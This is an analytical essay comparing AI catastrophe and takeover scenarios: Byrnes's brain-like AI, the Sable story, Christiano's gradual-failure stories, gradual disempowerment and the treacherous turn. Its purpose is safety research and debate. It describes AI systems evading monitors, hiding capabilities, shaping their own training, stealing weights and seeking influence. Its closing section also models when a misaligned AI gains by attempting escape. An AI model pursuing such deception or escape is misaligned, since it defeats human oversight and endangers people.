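Byrnes answered that a part can be useful to an animal without letting an AI do anything that LLMs cannot already do. Only a nearly complete system would pass his starting threshold. On imitation, he gave the example of Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and tries to work out what he meant. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up would get in the way of understanding them. He also argued that a mixed system no better than an LLM would not yet have reached the point where his 0 to 30 person-years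 begin.

Part of this defence depends on Byrnes measuring the remaining distance to superintelligence from the point when a new method first counts as impressive. As LLMs improve, the method has to do more to impress, so that distance gets shorter even if the research is no easier. But better LLMs also change the world in which the new method arrives. Byrnes compared LLMs to the older Go programs and his new method to AlphaGo and its successors. This comparison is a poor fit for a "brain in a box in a basement" because, as Greenblatt pointed out, it would mean LLMs first taking over a large share of human work and a project with vast computing power then overtaking them.

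### What language models did in 2026

Byrnes's scenario matters most if LLMs stop short of superintelligence. He wrote in 2025 that they would remain a productivity tool, like programming software and Google, and would not become autonomous researchers. His example of something far beyond them was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to show that a valuable discovery can go unmade for a long time even with a $1 million prize on offer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with its model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but recalled that "Claude far outpaced me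 near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This is strong evidence that AI is not limited to what humans already know, since no human had the proof. The comparison with programming software also looks wrong now. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

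Discussing earlier AI mathematics in the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes argued that LLMs absorb the ideas people have built up and then adjust them slightly. Mathematicians with the right background could understand the new results quickly, without learning a new body of theory. AlphaZero, by contrast, went past centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours of training. Byrnes still thought there was a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs cannot do, "not now and not ever".

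The Riemann proof weakens that narrower claim but doesn't refute it. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and Alpöge was there to guide the work. Someone building a company, by contrast, has to choose goals and recover from mistakes over several years, often without knowing for months whether a decision was right. But the list of things that only a new kind of AI could do is shrinking, and Byrnes gives no reason in either piece why it should stop.

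The proof is also evidence about who would find Byrnes's missing method. He expected humans to find it, with LLMs as helpful tools. If an LLM can help settle a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years, it might help find this method too, and the largest AI companies can put the most LLMs to work on it. Byrnes said he wasn't sure this would matter, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But it does matter for where a failure starts, because a discovery inside a large company would happen in a place that governments know about and where other people are already watching AI systems for misbehaviour.

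### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of a fictional AI company called Galvanic, which has just finished training a new model called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, thinks better when it runs on more machines, and does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the plot in detail, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes many of the technical passages.

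Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, using 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. If each of Sable's lists of numbers held as much meaning as one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think through them all.

Sable spends only a small part of this effort on the mathematics and the rest on learning and improving how it thinks. After about an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring tools, which worked on earlier models, no longer recognise thoughts about escape. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants without Galvanic's restrictions.

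Sable has no direct connection to the internet, so it uses Galvanic's own training process. It knows that Galvanic will adjust the model the next day to strengthen whatever thinking led to correct answers, so while solving some of the problems, it repeats thoughts that it wants future copies of itself to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds the proof back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, carry out the training, and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

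The customers' copies begin to coordinate. They steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the AI, and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. Sable then considers making itself smarter but faces its own alignment problem, because further training might change its aims and it does not understand itself well enough to redesign its mind by hand. It settles for tampering with a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public.

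Over the next five months, Sable quietly gathers money and influence and begins to sabotage rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population within six months. The survivors depend on the smaller version of Sable for medical treatment and hand over more and more work to robots. Sable comes to understand its own mind only three years after the overnight test. It can then improve itself without losing its aims, and it rapidly becomes superintelligent, after which humans go extinct.

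*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, presents the story as one of many ways events could go, not as a forecast, and says the outcome is easier to foresee than the path. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, the authors explain that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version. If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story would have gone almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence.

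### Where the story needs a jump

The overnight test is the most abrupt part. Galvanic's safeguards worked when it tried them on earlier models. But a new way of using many machines at once lets Sable think far more than any previous model, and the safeguards fail within hours. If the same change had taken a year, Galvanic might have noticed its monitoring tools missing some of a weaker model's thoughts and had time to fix the tools.

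Most of the later events need an AI that is capable and patient but not vastly superhuman. Sable hides an ability, steals a file, earns and steals money, and waits. Galvanic's ordinary business decisions also help Sable, because the company trains the unwanted thoughts into the model and sells it. The failure is confined to one project for a few days before those sales spread it.

The pandemic is a separate difficulty because Sable has to get the biology right with little chance to experiment. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, says the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do such work without many rounds of slow laboratory tests.

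The video series AI in Context made its own version of the story for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, titled *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* In this version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like a larger version of current LLMs. AI in Context made these changes partly to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough, without the original story's technical novelties.

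In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also list other ways the story could have begun. In one, LLM progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm, which is close to Byrnes's scenario. In another, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears. Then, on an otherwise normal day, the AIs become able to remove humans from control if they act together. The failure in that version is not confined, because AIs are at work everywhere by then.

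### Does the book's argument depend on foom?

In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier argued that the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on fast takeoff. The book claims that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligent AI. To Collier, this makes sense only if the dangerous AI is so different from earlier ones that studying them teaches researchers too little. If AI improves gradually, she argued, developers can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. She complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

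Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that the story deliberately has Sable take over without an intelligence explosion. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft, but they have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, a company that survives a takeover attempt by a weak AI has learned something useful, but it still has no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

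Collier then withdrew part of her criticism in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreeing that "FOOM" was the wrong word but maintaining that the book needs a "pretty radical discontinuity". She wrote that Sable wakes up overnight with the ability and the desire to escape. Other commenters objected that only the ability was new. The book mentions that AI models were already having thoughts about avoiding retraining in 2024, and Sable is the first one able to act on them successfully. One defender of the Sable story granted that real progress would probably be somewhat smoother but thought the jump was no stranger than some that AI companies have made from one model to the next. Another conceded that Sable acquires a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same moment, and that a more continuous story might not have had that.

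Harms and Collier partly answer different questions. Harms shows that even if AI improves slowly, there could be a last mistake, after which nobody can correct the AI. Collier asks how well prepared people would be when they reached that point. She also doubts that any fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because whether an AI could do so depends on how people and other AIs respond. A gradual rise in ability would give them time to build defences.

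The story does not need foom, since Sable becomes superintelligent years after it escapes, when humans have already lost control. The book's title makes a stronger claim, that disaster is close to certain with anything like current methods. To support that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that lessons from weaker AIs will nearly always fail when they are needed most. A sudden jump in capability would be a good reason to expect this. Without one, the book relies on past failures of safeguards, such as LLMs that refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Portuguese. Such failures are good grounds for serious worry but weaker grounds for certainty, as Collier notes, because many other safeguards have worked.

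### Computing power, visibility and the last chance to intervene

Both accounts begin with one project, but an outsider would see very different things in the months beforehand.

| | Byrnes's brain-like AI | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One gaming GPU, or about ten data-centre chips for faster training | 200,000 GPUs for the overnight test, then 2,000 after the escape |
| How it looks beforehand | An obscure research method, less useful than LLMs | A leading company's newest model |
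| Time to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years after the first impressive results | About 3 years after the overnight test |
| Last good chance to intervene | While the developers are still testing it | Before Galvanic releases it to customers |

The amount of computing power a project uses matters because governments can count large data centres. According to Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors would easily find Galvanic. They could also find Sable's 2,000 GPUs if the GPUs' owners noticed the misuse and reported it. Byrnes's ten-chip project would be just over the limit, but it could comply by giving up two chips and waiting slightly longer. Inspectors would never notice a project that used a gaming GPU.

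Byrnes's project also attracts attention only when little time remains. In a forum discussion, Byrnes said that somebody may have discovered the basic method ten or more years ago, since there are many alternatives to LLMs that few people have heard of. He thought that people who wait for obvious signs, such as an AI of this kind using language and solving problems that LLMs cannot, would have 0 to 2 years left. In the Sable story, everyone knows that Galvanic has a powerful new model, but they can't see its reasoning or the abilities it conceals.

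Galvanic has several chances to prevent the disaster. Better monitoring could alert the engineers in time to stop the test. The next morning, they could study Sable's reasoning before training the model on it, and could delay the release for a few months. The book suggests that if Galvanic did notice and stop, a rival with fewer safeguards might carry on. Even after the theft, someone could trace the missing file or the misused computers while Sable still had only 2,000 GPUs and no way to improve itself. Each of these steps would have to happen before people came to depend on Sable for medicine and labour.

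Byrnes's developers have fewer chances. If they were far ahead and had kept the method secret, they could slow down and test each version, but he thinks this would gain them months at best. It would also be hard to tell from a test what the AI could do, because it keeps learning and might work out next week what it fails to understand today. By the time it escaped, it would be superintelligent or close to it, whereas Sable spends three years below that level. Byrnes therefore wants methods for isolating and testing such an AI to be ready while it still appears useless.

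## Failure in a slow takeoff

Byrnes's scenario requires an AI that is almost useless until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Christiano thinks technology rarely develops like this. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one first.

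Suppose a company is about to finish an AI that can do the work of a million good engineers. On Christiano's reasoning, someone would already have an AI that does the work of half a million, and businesses and armies would be using it. The new AI would face rivals nearly as strong as itself in a world that earlier AIs had transformed, so it probably could not take over by surprise.

In reply to Yudkowsky and Byrnes's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for skill with technology, so an easy improvement could go unmade for a very long time. A company might likewise go from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units if its chief executive had forgotten to set up a sales department and then set one up. But this only happens to a company that has ignored profit for years, and AI companies compete too hard to leave such large gains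 untouched.

The argument fails if the slightly worse version is useless. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic, and Byrnes thinks a nearly complete version of the brain's learning method would be similarly useless. Language models have so far followed Christiano's pattern, with people using each generation before the next arrived. That is good evidence about language models but little evidence about a method nobody has found yet.

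### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two ways that gradual progress could end in catastrophe: "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

In the whimper scenario, trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many kinds of message and keeping the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap in how well these two kinds of task can be done. He expects institutions to rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, and AI to become extremely good at optimizing for them.

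In one of Christiano's examples, a city lets an AI system run its police force and scores the system on the number of reported crimes and complaints. At first it sends patrols to the right streets, and crime falls along with the reports. After a few years the easy improvements run out, and the system finds that it can also lower its score by making the reporting forms longer or having officers persuade victims that a complaint would be pointless. Christiano expects such a system to eventually hide its failures and to manipulate and coerce citizens.

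The first visible harm might be that a hospital treats more stab wounds while reported assaults go down. A journalist notices, and the city adds hospital admissions to the system's score. That helps for a while, but the system can now raise its score by influencing hospital records too. As the system grows more complicated, people can no longer design the corrections themselves and have to use a second AI, which they also judge by something they can measure.

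People could reasonably fail to see this as the start of a catastrophe. The city has had what looks like an ordinary scandal over crime figures, and it has fixed the problem. Elsewhere, similar systems are making people richer and apparently safer. Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree about whether things are going well, because the forces taking control away from humans will look much like corporate lobbying. He writes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Some countries might slow down anyway, but he thinks they would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

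### Systems that fail together

In the second story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, or to serve an aim that nobody gave them. Training could produce such systems by accident. Developers keep the versions of a model that score well, and a model that seeks influence has a reason to score well because developers give successful models more responsibility. Its results might be the same as those of a model that only aims to do the job.

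Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen, but he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. Many different aims would give an AI a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what the developers intended. One reassuring possibility is that training shapes a model's aims before the model is clever enough to benefit from pretending.

He also imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs. Suppose it arranges freight. For several years it delivers on time and charges fair prices, because its customers would otherwise leave. Then one morning it moves their deposits abroad and stops answering messages.

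The first visible harm is a theft, and investigators would probably treat it as fraud or a software fault. They might never find out which aim the AI had. As Christiano points out, no clear line separates a system whose proxy has broken down from one that was never pursuing the proxy. Regulators might respond with stricter audits, which would remove the careless systems and leave any that behave well whenever an auditor might be watching. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning shot.

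At first, other companies can take over the work of a corporation that disappears. The danger grows as AI takes over ports, power stations and police forces, until society could no longer recover if many of these systems failed at once. An AI that misbehaves alone can still expect people to shut it down, but during a war or a serious cyberattack it might expect to keep whatever it seizes.

Such a shock would change the situation for many systems at once, so they could turn on people without planning it together. The freight systems might stop honouring contracts, leaving hospitals without supplies, and security systems might resist being switched off. Other AIs would fail because their training had not prepared them for such conditions, and frightened people would make mistakes too. Even at this stage, the catastrophe might look like the collapse of a complicated economy after a disaster.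 People would see the difference when they tried to rebuild and found powerful AIs that they could not remove.

Christiano adds that humans could lose control without any collapse. For example, generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. One commenter on the post worried that readers would think these stories involve no violence. The commenter said that any effective army would consist of robots by then.

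The whimper scenario needs fewer assumptions about how AIs think, because institutions already chase targets at the expense of what the targets are meant to measure. It is less clear that this would end in a permanent loss of control, since people might keep finding adequate corrections. The bang scenario has a more convincing final step but depends on hidden aims surviving training in many systems. Christiano thinks a fast enough takeoff would bring the same basic problems, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

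### Sorting the scenarios

Other stories change one or two of these assumptions. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines a "production web" of automated companies that maximise output until they use up things people need, such as drinking water. In his faster version, the "flash economy", several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. People get free housing and food in the first year and depend completely on the machines by the second. Christiano later wrote a story in which AIs try to make the world look good to human judges. An early sign of trouble is a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned.

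The stories differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, how many AIs end up in control, and what those AIs pursue.

| Scenario | Progress | AIs in control | What they pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | A badly specified aim, or an unrelated one |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump, over months | Several | Output in their own industries |
| Christiano's whimper | Gradual | Many | Proxies fairly close to what people want |
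| Christiano's factory story | Gradual | Many | Whatever looks good to human judges |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Output |
| Christiano's bang | Gradual | Many | Unrelated aims, such as avoiding shutdown |
| Kokotajlo's single winner | Gradual | One | Misaligned aims of any kind |

What the AIs pursue affects how much warning people get. An AI has no reason to avoid harm that doesn't affect its score. If a company's AI is scored only on output, it might poison a river in full view of the town. An AI scored on the town's approval would avoid this or hide it. So scoring AIs on better proxies for what people want should make the early years safer and delay the point of no return, but also make problems harder to see.

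Whether a single project could win despite gradual progress, as Kokotajlo expects, depends on how quickly discoveries spread. If AI made research a hundred times faster while discoveries still spread between companies at human speed, a one-year lead could be worth as much as a hundred-year lead today. If discoveries also spread a hundred times faster, the leader would gain no such advantage. Discoveries would probably spread faster than they do now, but not a hundred times faster.

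Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed leading researchers in AI safety and governance before ChatGPT existed. They asked how likely each kind of scenario would be, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave 16% to a sudden takeover by one superintelligence, 18% to the whimper, 16% to the bang, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else. The researchers had no single picture of failure in mind.

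### Disempowerment without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI rebelling. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders.

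If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may feel the same pressure from its rivals. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI even easier.

For a long time this could look like prosperity. US consumers account for about 70% of spending, or 70 units in an economy that produces 100 a year. Suppose AI raises output to 1,000 units and consumers' share falls to 15%. They now spend 150 units, more than twice as much as before, but their choices guide far less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

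The first visible harm might be higher food or electricity prices, which people could easily mistake for ordinary inflation. People may get no warning from wages either. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

The government could solve the economic problem by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, but this would make the political problem worse. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them. The paper compares this to oil-rich states, which can listen less to their people because they don't need to tax them.

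Each AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks, so there may be no early failure by a misaligned AI to detect. Monitoring every model for hidden aims would not help. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* suggested that this might be the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that society is too passive in this account. The feedback in it always makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and fight back, perhaps before the most powerful AIs exist. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of what AI might do could similarly cause political upheaval by itself.

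Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline. It would be surprising if people gave up so much power quietly, and open conflict would make the problem easier to notice. But resistance might not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and Christiano's point about countries that slow down also applies here.

### AI as a normal technology

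Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, and they also doubt that gradual progress would lead to an AI takeover. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

The essay distinguishes inventing AI methods from turning them into products and getting people to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. The essay argues that safety requirements slow adoption further wherever mistakes could cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not let the cars learn through crashes.

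Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar kinds of failure. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, appeared accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. During development, it had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Automated trading probably contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar measures can control more advanced AI, along with monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access.

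"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with an important decision. The paper accepts that a treacherous turn is possible but considers it an engineering problem, because developers can inspect the model's internals and use other AIs to look for deception.

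Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with Christiano on this point. All three expect AI to earn trust by doing less important work well. Narayanan and Kapoor think this filters out dangerous systems, while Christiano thinks an influence-seeking AI would pass the filter to gain influence. The filter should catch the clumsy robot, but whether it catches an AI that waits to misbehave depends on how well developers can detect aims that the AI's behaviour does not reveal.

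*AI as Normal Technology* contrasts transport with social media, where companies paid too little attention to safety and regulators were slow to act. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see what went wrong, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. The social media example fits the whimper scenario rather well. If many AI failures resemble it, the usual process of accident, blame and repair may not work.

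Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought it might be possible but expected AI's role in research to grow gradually. Narayanan (2026) said in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past. He still did not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

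In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL, whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They also want society to become better at withstanding AI failures, with alignment as only one of several defences.

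Their evidence about slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every industry at once, but it is less reassuring about an AI that causes harm inside the company that built it. The original essay assumes that the risks come mainly from deployment, but an AI that escapes during testing could cause harm before the company releases it.

### What counts as early

In a slow takeoff, AI is already widespread by the time of an early failure. Thousands of organisations may use it every day, but the failure counts as early because humans have only begun to lose control and still make most of the important decisions. The police system that hides crimes and the freight company that steals deposits would both be early in this sense.

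People could still shut down either of them. If many organisations rented the same model from one developer, that developer could also withdraw it from all of them. But this would not affect copies that customers ran on their own computers, or other developers' models, which might have learned the same behaviour from similar training.

Switching off AI becomes harder as people hand over more work to it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Humans would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could prevent them from reversing the change. He said almost everyone "doing anything in the world", including the AIs, would oppose a reversal. The first failures would come well before that, when people could still manage without any particular system but could no longer switch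 AI off from a single place.

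## Whether an early misaligned AI would hide or give itself away

People can most easily stop a misaligned AI while it is still weak, but they will try only if they notice that something is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI's ordinary work to expose bad aims, while Christiano expects some AIs to do good work to gain influence. Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier disagreed about this in the case of a single AI growing more capable.

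### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a misaligned AI cooperates until its developers can no longer retrain it or shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*, in which a king asks his daughters how much they love him before dividing his kingdom. Two flatter him, then turn on him once they have the land.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "strategic betrayal" for a treacherous turn in which the AI deliberately pretends to be aligned, but the turn can also happen without any pretence. For example, an AI that aims to make people smile would tell good jokes and be helpful while it is weak, because that is the best it can do. It would have no hidden plan for anyone to detect until much later, when it might discover that it could paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles, which is one of Bostrom's examples of a goal going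 wrong.

In his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Goertzel accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) and an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that an AI would find it easier to have human values than to fake them. Human values are complicated, and an AI that faked them would have to keep working out how a sincere AI would behave while also pursuing its real aims. He wrote that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He added that people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely.

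Goertzel attached two conditions to this argument. People have to teach the AI these values consistently, in real situations, as it approaches human intelligence. The AI must also have little more computing power than it needs to do as its teachers ask.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) developed Goertzel's view into a direct rival to the treacherous turn and named it the "sordid stumble". An AI with bad aims stumbles when it reveals them before it can deceive people. It may not yet know which behaviour people will object to, or it may know but hide it badly. Either way, its developers notice and can retrain it or shut it down.

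The condition about computing power looks doubtful now that companies let models reason at length before they answer. The Sable story gives an extreme example, in which an AI spends most of a mathematics test working on its own plans. Hiding a bad aim may also take fewer lies than Goertzel suggests. An AI that writes software can seem trustworthy just by writing good software, and it only has to lie if somebody asks a question whose honest answer would reveal its aim.

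Goertzel's essay drew on an argument by the researcher Richard Loosemore. Suppose people ask an AI to maximise human happiness and it decides to rewire their brains. Loosemore argued that an AI this foolish would have failed much simpler requests long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. This is a good reason to expect an AI that misunderstands people to make obvious mistakes early. The argument is less convincing for an AI that understands people well but has other aims, because training would reward it for moving the block correctly whatever its aims.

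### How long the clumsy stage lasts

Baum and colleagues describe three stages in the growth of an AI that makes a treacherous turn. At first it can do only simple tasks, so it doesn't matter if its aims differ from people's. At an intermediate level, it realises that its aims differ, that people would shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to share people's aims. In the last stage, it takes control.

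The intermediate stage combines two developments that could happen at different times. An AI might have a reason to deceive people well before it is any good at it. Dividing that stage in two gives four:

| Stage | The AI's situation | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | It has not noticed any conflict between its aims and people's | Useful work and honest mistakes |
| Clumsy | It has a reason to deceive people but does it badly | Lies and broken rules that a careful reviewer can catch |
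| Patient | It deceives people well but could not yet defeat them | Good behaviour |
| Strong | It expects to win | An attempt to take control |

The sordid stumble happens in the clumsy stage, so the dispute is largely about how long that stage lasts. If it lasts for years, the AI's developers will probably catch the stumble. If it lasts a day, or if the AI becomes a skilled deceiver before it has any reason to deceive, there may be no stumble for them to notice.

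A fast takeoff shortens this stage. Suppose an AI becomes clumsy at 40 points on some scale of ability and patient at 50, and that reviewers have a 20% chance each month of catching it in between. If it gains one point a month, the clumsy stage lasts ten months and reviewers have about an 89% chance of catching it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it gains two points a day, the stage lasts five days and the chance drops to about 4%. The faster AI might make as many mistakes in five days as the slower one makes in ten months, but people would have only those five days to find the mistakes, understand them and decide what to do.

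Baum and colleagues estimated a 60% chance that people would fail to contain a self-improving AI if Bostrom is right about deception, and a 50% chance if Goertzel is right. They chose a small difference because containment also depends on other things, such as the speed of takeoff. Combined with their other estimates, this difference raises the probability of catastrophe from about 25% to about 30%. They had little confidence in these numbers and offered them mainly as an illustration.

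They also thought the sordid stumble much more plausible, giving it 90% of the weight. One reason, which no longer holds, was that AIs in 2017 could learn to recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies.

### Evidence from recent models

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites a study by Hagendorff, which found that leading language models could understand deception and create false beliefs in others, though nobody had trained them to deceive. Earlier, less capable models could not do this at all. If this skill comes with general ability, an AI could have it before it has any reason to use it, and the stage in which it deceives clumsily might be very short or never happen.

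LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives a related reason to doubt the sordid stumble. Many tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but relatively few reward it for sharing people's aims exactly. Training might therefore improve its ability to deceive faster than it corrects its aims.

But models have also been clumsy at deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio. The model received an insider tip and a message that the company badly needed better results. When it later reported to its manager, it sometimes lied about the reason for its trade. It wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using inside information, so anyone who read the reasoning could see the lie. The researchers had designed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the experiment does not show how often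 models lie in ordinary use.

Goertzel had suggested in his review that researchers study treacherous turns in AIs below human level, to learn when they happen. Experiments like this one are a start, but they are harder to interpret if the model realises it is being tested. Some recent models have said they suspected this. A model that suspects a test may be right and may have nothing to hide, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it would behave when it thought the stakes were real.

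Developers can also unintentionally make misbehaviour harder to see. If training penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them but keep taking them. This could shorten the stage in which a misaligned AI is too clumsy to hide its misbehaviour.

Whether a misaligned AI is caught depends on its reviewers as well as on the AI. Baum and colleagues point out that close scrutiny can expose even a skilled deceiver, while a, poor one can succeed if nobody is looking hard. So the same model might be caught at a company that reads its reasoning carefully and go unnoticed at one that is rushing to release it.

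### Act now or wait

An AI that is good at deception might still act too early if it expects to lose its chance by waiting. Suppose a misaligned AI could try to escape from its developers now, with probability p of success. If it waits, it will have a better chance, P, but there is a probability q that the developers replace it with a new model first. Suppose also that failure and replacement are equally bad for it. Waiting then succeeds with probability (1 − q)P, so the AI should wait when

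(1 − q)P > p

Let P be 0.9. If q is 0.3, waiting succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the AI acts now only if its chance of succeeding now is above 63%. If q is 0.95, waiting succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the AI acts now if its chance is above 4.5%. In that case it would make an attempt with only a 5% chance of success, because waiting is even less likely to work.

Frequent retraining makes clumsy early attempts more likely. If developers have a 10% chance of replacing a model each month, the chance that they have replaced it is about 27% after three months and 95% after 28 months. A misaligned model that needs two more years to become strong enough will probably be replaced first, so it has a reason to risk an early attempt.

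A fast takeoff could also reduce the warning people get, because the AI risks little by waiting if the better chance is only weeks away. A new model might replace the old one every few days, though, which would raise q again. But if an AI is designing its own successors, it may be able to pass on its aims, and then it loses much less by being replaced.

One proposal tries to use this incentive to make progress safer. Companies would announce every large training run and stop it once the new model was more than 5% better than the best previous one on a standard measure. They would also have to train each new leading model from scratch, so that it was less likely to inherit the old one's aims. A misaligned model would then expect a stronger rival soon, which would give it a reason to attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail. The attempt would alert everyone to the danger. The proposal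 is meant as a last alarm in case alignment methods fail.

An alarm of this kind could be extremely harmful. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) warns that an AI that acted too early could fail to take over the world and still kill hundreds of millions of people. He calls enough power to threaten human society with catastrophe a "major strategic advantage", which is less than an AI would need to defeat everyone.

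Sotala's point also shows that success can mean different things, which the calculation leaves out. An AI might only want more freedom to act, or protection from a stronger AI that it expects to appear later. It could attempt either long before it could take over the world. But an AI that gets much of what it wants by cooperating has more to lose from a failed attempt, so it would need better odds than the formula suggests.

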